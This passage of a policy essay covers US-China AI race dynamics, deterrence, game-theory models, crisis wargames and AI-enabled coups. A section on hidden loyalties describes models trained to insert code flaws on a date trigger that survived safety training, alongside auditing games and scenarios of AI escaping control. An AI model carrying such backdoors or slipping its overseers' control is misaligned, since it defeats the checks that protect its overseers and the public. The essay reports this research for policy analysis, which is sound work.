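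The two sides also disagree about whether a state should protect its data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues compare fortification to missile defence, which can frighten rivals because it lets its owner attack without fearing retaliation. Mazarr compares it to the hardened silos and submarines that made each superpower confident that it could survive a first strike. He would hide, disperse and defend AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over racing or restricting progress.

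Both comparisons can be right, depending on what the data centre is for. Protecting ordinary AI services would reduce the gains from attacking them. Fortifying a secret project aimed at a world monopoly would look much more like a shield for an attack, and might persuade a rival to strike before the builders had finished.

### How likely is sabotage?

Delaney, who reviewed the debate in December 2025, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each.

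| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements and apply only to the United States and China. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by twenty gives 8 percent. Even at 8 percent, a government planning a monopoly would be taking a serious risk of conflict with a nuclear power.

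The first claim depends on how Chinese leaders see AI. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of serious strategic disadvantage approaching. They expected gradual competition in which wide use of AI would matter as much as having the best model. The October 2026 draft export rules show that Beijing wants more control over its strongest models, but not necessarily that it fears defeat.

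Private ownership of the American labs might not reassure China much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, an American lab could alarm Beijing even if Washington had no plans to take it over.

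Russia may be more dangerous than China because it has less chance of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack. These are Western conjectures, not Russian statements of policy, but they fit the logic of the commitment problem, in which a state that can't catch up expects to lose more by waiting.

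### Matching the project or stealing from it

Trying to match the leader is the least aggressive response, and China's companies are already doing it. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) explains that an ability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so a follower can often wait. In the example, a rival that could keep its chance of winning at 35 percent had no reason to fight.

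Matching the leader is less reassuring if the leader suddenly speeds up, because the follower would then be months behind when delay mattered most. Matching also takes more chips than China has. A crash programme meant only to keep up might look to the other side like a bid for monopoly, which would make both governments more willing to take risks with safety.

Theft is quicker and cheaper. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a model's weights if it wanted to, which would keep it competitive even if its own labs fell behind. Unlike sabotage, theft also gives the state a useful model. But a state with fewer chips than its rival would have to keep stealing to stay level.

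A would-be monopolist needs strong security to keep its monopoly, but preventing theft removes one of the rival's safer ways to keep up. The measures Delaney lists for people who want MAIM to work include leaving labs below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening. Weak security would also let in terrorists and criminals, so it would be a poor substitute for inspections that states had agreed to.

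### Joining others or making a deal

Countries outside both projects could act together. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A closed American project would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, so it would depend on countries it might be shutting out. Both are close American partners, so China would struggle to recruit them against the United States. But even allies would have reason to object to a recursion, since an AI that escaped control would threaten them too.

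Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a group of states could respond to dangerous projects with graduated penalties. They might first refuse to sell chips, then impose tariffs or embargoes, and threaten force only in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the coalition would have published the safety standards it was enforcing. But a coalition would be hard to hold together, because the leading AI state could offer each member access to its AI in return for leaving, much as Aschenbrenner proposes.

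A rival could also ask for a deal of that kind, but it would have to trust the leader to honour it. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, the penalty for breaking a promise has to matter to a country that has become vastly more powerful, and ordinary damage to its reputation may not. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely promised restraint might leave office, or think differently once world dominance became possible.

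They propose that the United States could make a promise more believable by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, changing who can authorise the use of those systems, or building chips that prevent certain uses. Delaney describes a stronger version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would also block attempts to build a replacement AI without that rule. China would want to check that the rule was in place, but the United States might not want to give it the access to do so.

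Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gave each of these a 50 percent chance and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of the outcome it feared at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep it from attacking. The leader's promises would need to last only until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself, but a leader seeking a permanent monopoly could not offer it that prospect.

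## Would two competing state projects cut corners on safety?

A state that fell behind in the race to AGI could try to catch up by doing less safety work, which slows a project down but makes its AI less likely to cause harm or escape control. The leader might then cut its own safety work to protect its lead. Nobody has watched two governments race to AGI, so the evidence comes mainly from simple mathematical models and exercises in which officials and experts act out a crisis.

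### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

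Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A parameter called enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know this. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by choosing any safety level below 0.7. At full enmity the follower would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader would then lower its own safety level to get back in front, the follower would lower its level again, and so on until the leader's level reached 0.3, when the follower could win only by going below zero. The leader would then win, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

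At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.6. The follower would then get 0.3 (half of 0.6) if the leader wins and at most 0.3 if it wins itself, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team wins at any level of enmity, but more enmity makes its AI more dangerous.

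Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these average chances of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
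|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.25 | 0% | 17% | 27% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.25 | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, and the cut would make its AI more dangerous even if the team was going to win anyway. A team that can see a rival close behind knows that its precautions may make it lose. But with two teams and little enmity, full knowledge is slightly safer than partial knowledge, because each team can see when it has a comfortable lead.

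In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where no group knows how capable it or its rivals are, because groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish measurements of their progress, and outsiders estimate the Chinese lag in months, so the race has moved towards the case where each side knows the other's progress.

The results also depend on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, two hostile teams that knew nothing about either team's capability would have a 50 percent chance of disaster instead of none. If capability hardly mattered, every team would abandon its precautions.

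### From many companies to two states

In the model, going from five teams to two makes the race safer if enmity stays the same. With full enmity and full knowledge, the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 42 percent. A longer lead also allows more safety. If the leader's nearest American competitor is closer behind than China is, merging the two American teams would lengthen the lead over the nearest remaining rival.

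But enmity would probably change. The head of one AI company would hardly see a competitor's safe AGI as equivalent to a catastrophe, but a government that expected to lose its independence to a rival state might. If five companies with an enmity of 0.25 gave way to two states with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 27 percent to 42 percent. Nobody can measure enmity, so these figures show only that a merger could raise or lower the risk. The companies' race also already involves some national hostility, because American and Chinese labs compete with each other.

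Hostility between the United States and China has already affected one safety measure. The review period in President Trump's June 2026 order fell from 90 days to 30 after executives argued that a longer one would slow American labs in their competition with China, though the executives also had commercial reasons to want a short review.

Besides carrying a greater risk of war, a race between governments differs from a race between companies in ways the model leaves out. A government can impose the same safety rules on all the companies it regulates, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. On the other hand, a president could pause a single national project with one order, while pausing five companies would probably take a new law.

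Secrecy may not make state projects safer, even though the model is safest when no team knows how capable any team is. Teams in the model never hold false beliefs, but a government with poor intelligence might assume the worst. If it believed its rival was level with it, it would behave as though it had no lead. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

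The model assumes that every precaution slows a project down, which may be too pessimistic. An army has little use for an AI system that ignores orders, so a state project would do some safety work just to get a usable product. It would have less reason to do the slower work of checking whether an obedient system was hiding something.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Every team in that model races and chooses only how careful to be. States could also agree not to race. People who think such an agreement is hopeless often compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, even though both would be better off if neither did.

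Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has a different structure, which they call a trust dilemma and other writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game. In this table of their payoffs, the first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

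An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The table has two equilibria. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 and would get only 2 by racing. If both race, each gets 1 and would get 0 by stopping. Both countries prefer the first equilibrium, while a prisoner's dilemma has only the second. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 would turn this table into a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would then race whatever the other did.

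In a trust dilemma, each country has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that China will. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still be useful. But the 11 percent threshold depends on the large payoff that Katzke and Futerman give to mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the United States would have to be at least 50 percent sure that China would hold back.

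They justify the low payoff for racing alone with the racers' own assumption that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. If so, a rival might start a war to stop it, and losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Such a system would also probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled it could also overpower everyone else in that country.

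This trust dilemma need not conflict with the race model, in which knowing more about a rival makes teams less careful, because the effect depends on which facts a state learns. Washington would have a reason to relax if an inspector confirmed that China had no superintelligence project, but a reason to hurry if the inspector reported that China was a month behind.

### What decides which dilemma it is

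*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how the same race can be either kind of dilemma. In its model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between careful and hurried development. The winner gains more, but the loser also benefits from using AGI. If either country hurries, both face the extra danger.

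Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, it has a 70 percent chance. The table gives the American payoff for two sizes of the shared cost.

| Who hurries | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only the United States | 66 | 56 |
| Only China | 34 | 24 |
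| Both | 50 | 40 |

With a shared cost of 10, the United States does better by hurrying whatever China does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 20, it would rather be careful if China is careful, so this is a trust dilemma. The threshold is 16, the amount a country adds to its expected winnings by hurrying when the other does not. The threshold rises with the prize for coming first and with how much hurrying improves the odds of winning it.

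The dispute about racing is mostly about whether a decisive advantage from AGI would increase the danger of racing more than the reward for winning. Such an advantage would make coming first worth far more than coming second, which pushes the race towards a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman emphasise that it would also increase the danger. They could be right that the danger would increase more, but logic alone doesn't prove it.

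The two countries also have to agree on how great the danger is. If the United States put the shared harm at 20 and China put it at 10, China would hurry whatever the United States did. The United States would expect this and hurry too, because it would rather have a payoff of 40 than 24. The dispute in China over whether AGI is near makes such a mismatch quite plausible.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, a country that had to choose one pace for the whole race would stay careful if that earned it about 0.7 more per round than being the only one to hurry. If the chance were 50 percent, it would need to earn 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange while AGI still seems distant. However, careful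 development may not earn more at all, unless haste caused accidents that drove customers away.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, measures the danger as the chance that the winner loses control. If that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance passes 10 percent. If the disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates of 10 percent or more. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning very highly, since a superintelligence could perhaps save them from dying of old age, which would raise the threshold.

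That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because if neither side builds, neither loses. But the worse losing would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be 62 percent sure.

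### A 10 percent risk against a 20 percent risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would build superintelligence even though it might kill everyone. The United States is close to building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. China might then lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. This imaginary government thinks either result would be as bad as losing control itself, so it builds superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

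If nothing else changes, holding back becomes the better choice for the United States once the chance of a Chinese project falls below 10 percent. An agreement would only have to cut that chance by a little more than half, not eliminate it. China could be making the same calculation about the United States, so an agreement that reassured both governments could remove each one's reason to build.

The example depends heavily on treating defeat as equal to extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. People under foreign rule can still have children and may regain their freedom. A leader might answer that a superintelligence could make foreign rule permanent, or that conquest might kill millions, but neither is quite the same as everyone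 dying.

The next table assumes that China would have the same 10 percent chance of losing control.

| How bad defeat is compared with extinction | Hold back if the chance of China building is below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 10% |
| Half as bad | 18% |
| A tenth as bad | 53% |

At the original 20 percent, the United States should hold back if it thinks defeat is less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction. Someone in Brazil or Kenya might find the case for building even weaker, since they would share the risk of extinction but couldn't be sure of doing better under American dominance than Chinese dominance.

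The example also leaves out the risk of war. If building superintelligence carried a separate chance above about 11 percent of starting a war as bad as defeat, the United States would do better to hold back, even with the example's original numbers. But holding back could also lead to war if China went on to build superintelligence and the United States tried to stop it.

The 10 percent is uncertain too, and a race could raise it by leaving less time for safety work. If it rose above 20 percent, holding back would be better even for a government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction.

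### What players did in crisis games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and tried to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world.

The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country's government. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and when one bloc was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

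Players usually managed to cooperate only when governments imposed it. This is some evidence for state control, since a government that directs its labs can make them keep an agreement. Nationalising companies was easier for the Chinese side, while the American side found partnerships easier. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

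Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war over AI. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Their paper relies on a structured interview with the three senior facilitators, so it records their impressions rather than how often each outcome occurred. They designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which might have made catastrophes more common during play.

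RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and put all the players on one side. About 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a fictional two-stage crisis. Most play senior officials advising the American president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. In the first stage, intelligence reports reveal that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

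Participants split over whether to worry more about China or about the technology. Those who played down threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Opinions also depended on whether participants thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and on how much time they thought was left to act. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These disagreements were about the prize for coming first and the shared danger, the two quantities that determine which dilemma countries face in RAND's mathematical model.

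Participants agreed more about practical help. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules for American AI companies, and some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether a company or a foreign state had built AGI, since in the exercise it had to rely on their claims.

In another exercise, fear of falling behind led players to propose bolder actions. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which players learned that a new Chinese AI system was fixing the weaknesses that American spies used to get into Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and nobody could be certain who was responsible. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested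 stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They were ready to take these risks despite knowing very little about how good the Chinese system was.

Players in a crisis game sometimes wanted to work with China when they faced an AI that had escaped control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game, in which a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and at first nobody knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame, players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought they couldn't do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first hours could start a war with the country whose help they needed.

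In ten later RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, which ran until May 2026. Players worried that keeping pace with China could worsen unrest at home and that slowing down could lose ground abroad, and they found no easy answer.

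### What such games can show

These exercises are good at revealing the questions a decision depends on. A planner might not have guessed that officials would want entirely different policies depending on who launched a cyberattack, or that nobody would know how to check a company's claim to have AGI. Girven, a member of RAND's team, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. Governments can use the results to fix such gaps before a real crisis.

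The games can't show how likely a race or a war is. Designers choose the crisis, and players who spend two hours on a Chinese cyberattack will naturally propose ways to strike back. Players might be bolder than real officials because nobody dies if they choose badly, though real officials would also face pressure from voters, generals and allies. In the four runs of the rogue-AI exercise, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

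The exercises also provide very little evidence about China. In RAND's scenarios on the race and the rogue AI, China's moves are mostly scripted, so it can't respond to American restraint. Intelligence Rising had players for both governments, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The players' portrayals of China's leaders were probably even less reliable.

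RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a newer game, Breakwater, about when either country might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. RAND has published only initial observations from early plays. None of these games directly measures whether real labs do less safety work when a rival gets close. A better test would be to record how long each lab tests its models before release, and whether that time shrinks as its lead narrows.

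## Who would hold power if a government alone controlled AGI?

Winning the race would decide which country had AGI, but not who in that country would give it orders. In practice, a president, a party leader, a few officials or the head of the project would write the rules the AI followed and decide who could use it. People who favour a national project often write instead as though "the United States" or "China" would use AGI the way a single person might.

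### Rulers need people who can refuse

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. The regular army would not fight them. But millions of workers went on strike, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

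In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units opened fire. But a ruler who can't be sure which units will obey has a reason to be careful, even if nobody ends up refusing.

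The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought all governments depended on this kind of support. Her *Reflections on Violence* (1969) quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years", which was badly wrong about timing. In a later version of the essay, quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man kill whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

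AGI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator could build a completely loyal army and police force of drones and robots to put down uprisings. Strikes would also lose their force, because a strike hurts a government only if it needs the strikers. People at the companies that built the machines might keep a way to control them, and a foreign enemy might find one. Hacking a robot army is more tempting to an enemy than bombing an ordinary one, because the enemy can then use the robots itself.

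### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with coups that don't involve AI. Plotters usually control only a small part of the army. They seize the broadcaster and a few government buildings and try to persuade everyone else that they have already won, since officers who believe this won't risk their lives resisting. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but the plot collapses if too many people refuse to go along.

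A head of state could use AI to replace those people with systems that obey only the head of state. Davidson and his colleagues expect armies to be cautious about this, but competition with a foreign rival might lead them to move faster. The change could also come gradually and without robots, if officials used AI to watch opponents, write propaganda and search the constitution for loopholes until elections no longer threatened the people in office.

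Developers could also train a hidden loyalty into an AI system, meaning a purpose that ordinary tests don't reveal. A project leader whose AI did most of the research could have it build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on again. Years later the army might buy robots that passed every test and then took part in a coup.

Experiments have shown that developers can train hidden behaviour into a model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only ask the model questions and could not see its weights or training data. Auditors of a state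 project would therefore need that kind of access, which a secret project would be reluctant to give them.

A few officials could also keep the best model for themselves, perhaps by claiming that it was too dangerous to share, and set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design. They would need hardly any human staff, so few people would be able to warn the public. They might take over the army's existing robots instead of building their own.

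A national monopoly would make much of this easier. A company that hides a loyalty in its model today risks discovery by competitors and outside testers, and the government can buy from someone else. The leaders of a single project could keep the most capable AI from everyone who might check their power. But Davidson and his colleagues consider the heads of AI projects the most likely source of hidden loyalties, and a government could supervise those people more closely than it now supervises a company's chief executive.

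| Danger | Main safeguards in the study |
|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Rules that make AI refuse to help with a coup; several suppliers of military AI; a limit on how much of it one person commands |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security that also binds senior staff |
| Exclusive access | The same models for several independent bodies; openness about what models can do and how the project uses its compute |

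A monopoly would rule out one of these safeguards, because an army can't buy from several suppliers if only one project may build AGI. The study recommends against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. If a government centralised it anyway, Congress, the courts and independent inspectors could each have their own access to the model, so that they would not have to supervise a superintelligence without the help of one.

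A determined leader might abolish the safeguards on the way to power. Davidson and his colleagues reply that many leaders would try a coup only if they saw an easy chance, and that even powerful people should want protection as long as none of them knows who would win. They are probably right about most leaders, though some have attempted coups with poor odds.

Developers could also build AI to refuse certain orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Anthropic's published rules for Claude contain a similar idea. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) explains that the rules compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and that they apply even to requests from Anthropic. But the rules cover the company's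 general models, and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Outsiders therefore can't count on this safeguard in the military, where a coup would be most dangerous. A law-abiding AI would also offer little protection against a ruler who could change the law. In 1933, Germany's parliament voted for an act that let Hitler make laws without parliament's consent.

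History gives some reason to doubt that a rich democracy would fall to a coup. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy richer than Argentina had been in 1975 collapsed between 1950 and 1990. But all those countries had human armies, so the record is weak evidence about a country without one. Replacing more than a million American soldiers would take years, which would give Congress time to act if it noticed the danger.

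### A race won in secret

American supporters of a state project usually justify it as a defence of democracy against China. Katzke and Futerman argue that the project would undermine that democracy if it succeeded. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, it could also overpower Congress, the courts and the police. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

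Katzke and Futerman think an AI system would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, and that a race would not allow the time and public debate needed to work out those principles. They are not sure that anyone could make superintelligence compatible with democracy. If no one can, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a country could win the race and then suffer a "snap coup", perhaps because one engineer had put a back door into the system.

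The argument depends on its assumption about superintelligence. If AGI gave the United States a large lead but not the power to disarm China, it would not necessarily let a president override the country's own institutions. Secrecy alone does not end democracy either. Most of Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, yet a year after Hiroshima it passed a law that put the atomic bomb under the control of a civilian commission.

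### Did the atomic bomb enlarge the presidency for good?

The historian Garry Wills thought the atomic bomb did lasting damage to American democracy. In Wills and Myers's *Bomb Power* (2010), the transcript of a talk about his book of the same name, he said that presidents had taken emergency powers in earlier wars and mostly given them up afterwards, but that after 1945 the emergency never ended. The president alone could order a nuclear attack, because there might be no time to consult anyone. The country then needed bases, spies and loyalty checks to protect the bomb, and officials extended the secrecy around it to many other things. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told President Truman not to ask Congress to approve the Korean War, though Congress would gladly have done so, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act at once.

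Wills also explained why new presidents don't dismantle this system. Intelligence chiefs tell them that it took years to build, that they may need it one day, and that demoralized staff may start revealing secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *'Bomb Power' by Garry Wills* quotes his conclusion that "the momentum of accumulating powers in the executive is not easily reversed".

His critics think he blames the bomb for too much. Stephen Holmes, in the London Review of Books, points out that the presidency grew enormously during the Depression, before anyone had thought of building the bomb. Congress and the voters often pushed presidents towards aggressive policies. Kennedy escalated the Cuban missile crisis partly because he feared that Republicans would call him an appeaser. Holmes adds that the power to launch nuclear weapons has been of little practical use to presidents. Coffey (2011) quotes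 Alexander Hamilton, who remarked more than 150 years before the bomb that war naturally strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense.

In Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), Alex Wellerstein says that Truman did not know in advance about the second atomic bombing, and that he insisted on presidential control afterwards because he had developed a deep aversion to using the weapons. An excerpt from the book behind that interview, Wellerstein (2025), describes how Truman gave the bombs to the civilian commission while the military kept pressing for possession of them. Every later president inherited the power that Truman had created to restrain the generals.

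The nuclear record supports a narrower claim than Wills makes. The president's sole authority to order a launch has lasted eight decades, although Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, argued that the end of the Cold War made it possible to share the decision. The president's wider powers have grown and shrunk. The Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Nixon had to resign in 1974.

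The bomb also left people in the chain of command. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him for asking, but a launch still depended on officers who could question an order. AGI could watch journalists, replace the police and run ministries, which nuclear weapons can't do, so it would probably strengthen the presidency more than the bomb did.

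### When would the first project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, extends the argument beyond one country. The project that builds AGI has to decide what rules its systems will follow, and its governing board would probably have the final say. The board would therefore control those systems and everything they built. If a large enough intelligence recursion followed, the project might soon be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could then stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project might hand power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but that would be its own choice.

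Forethought says the project's board is more likely to take over if AI improves faster and for longer, and if the project doesn't depend on outsiders for that improvement. A slow or short burst of improvement would give other countries time to catch up. The project would also have to keep the AI under control, because otherwise the AI would take over instead of the board.

Of a private company, a single government and a group of allied governments, the company is the least likely to become a world government, since its own government has far more force and can step in once it sees how powerful the company is getting. No one inside the country could do that to a government's project, though other states could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they were given the model's weights. A group of allied governments would be harder to stop, because it could include the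 whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies.

Forethought nevertheless prefers a project run by several democracies, because if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. It also wants the arrangement to expire after a set number of years, when members could design a better one with AGI's help. It thinks going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from there to the whole world, because the first step multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million and the second by less than a hundred. This reasoning suits the rich democracies. Most people would live outside them, and it would matter little to those people how many foreign voters had chosen their rulers.

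Current figures don't point to a world government soon. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as before, and Chinese models trail by about seven months, so a rival would have time to react. The scenario requires a much sharper acceleration than anyone has measured. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule it out.

### Countries with neither project

Most countries would have no AGI of their own, and American decisions have already cut some of them off from AI models. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Even close allies lost access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* later reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to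 give their newest models to Britain's AI testing institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

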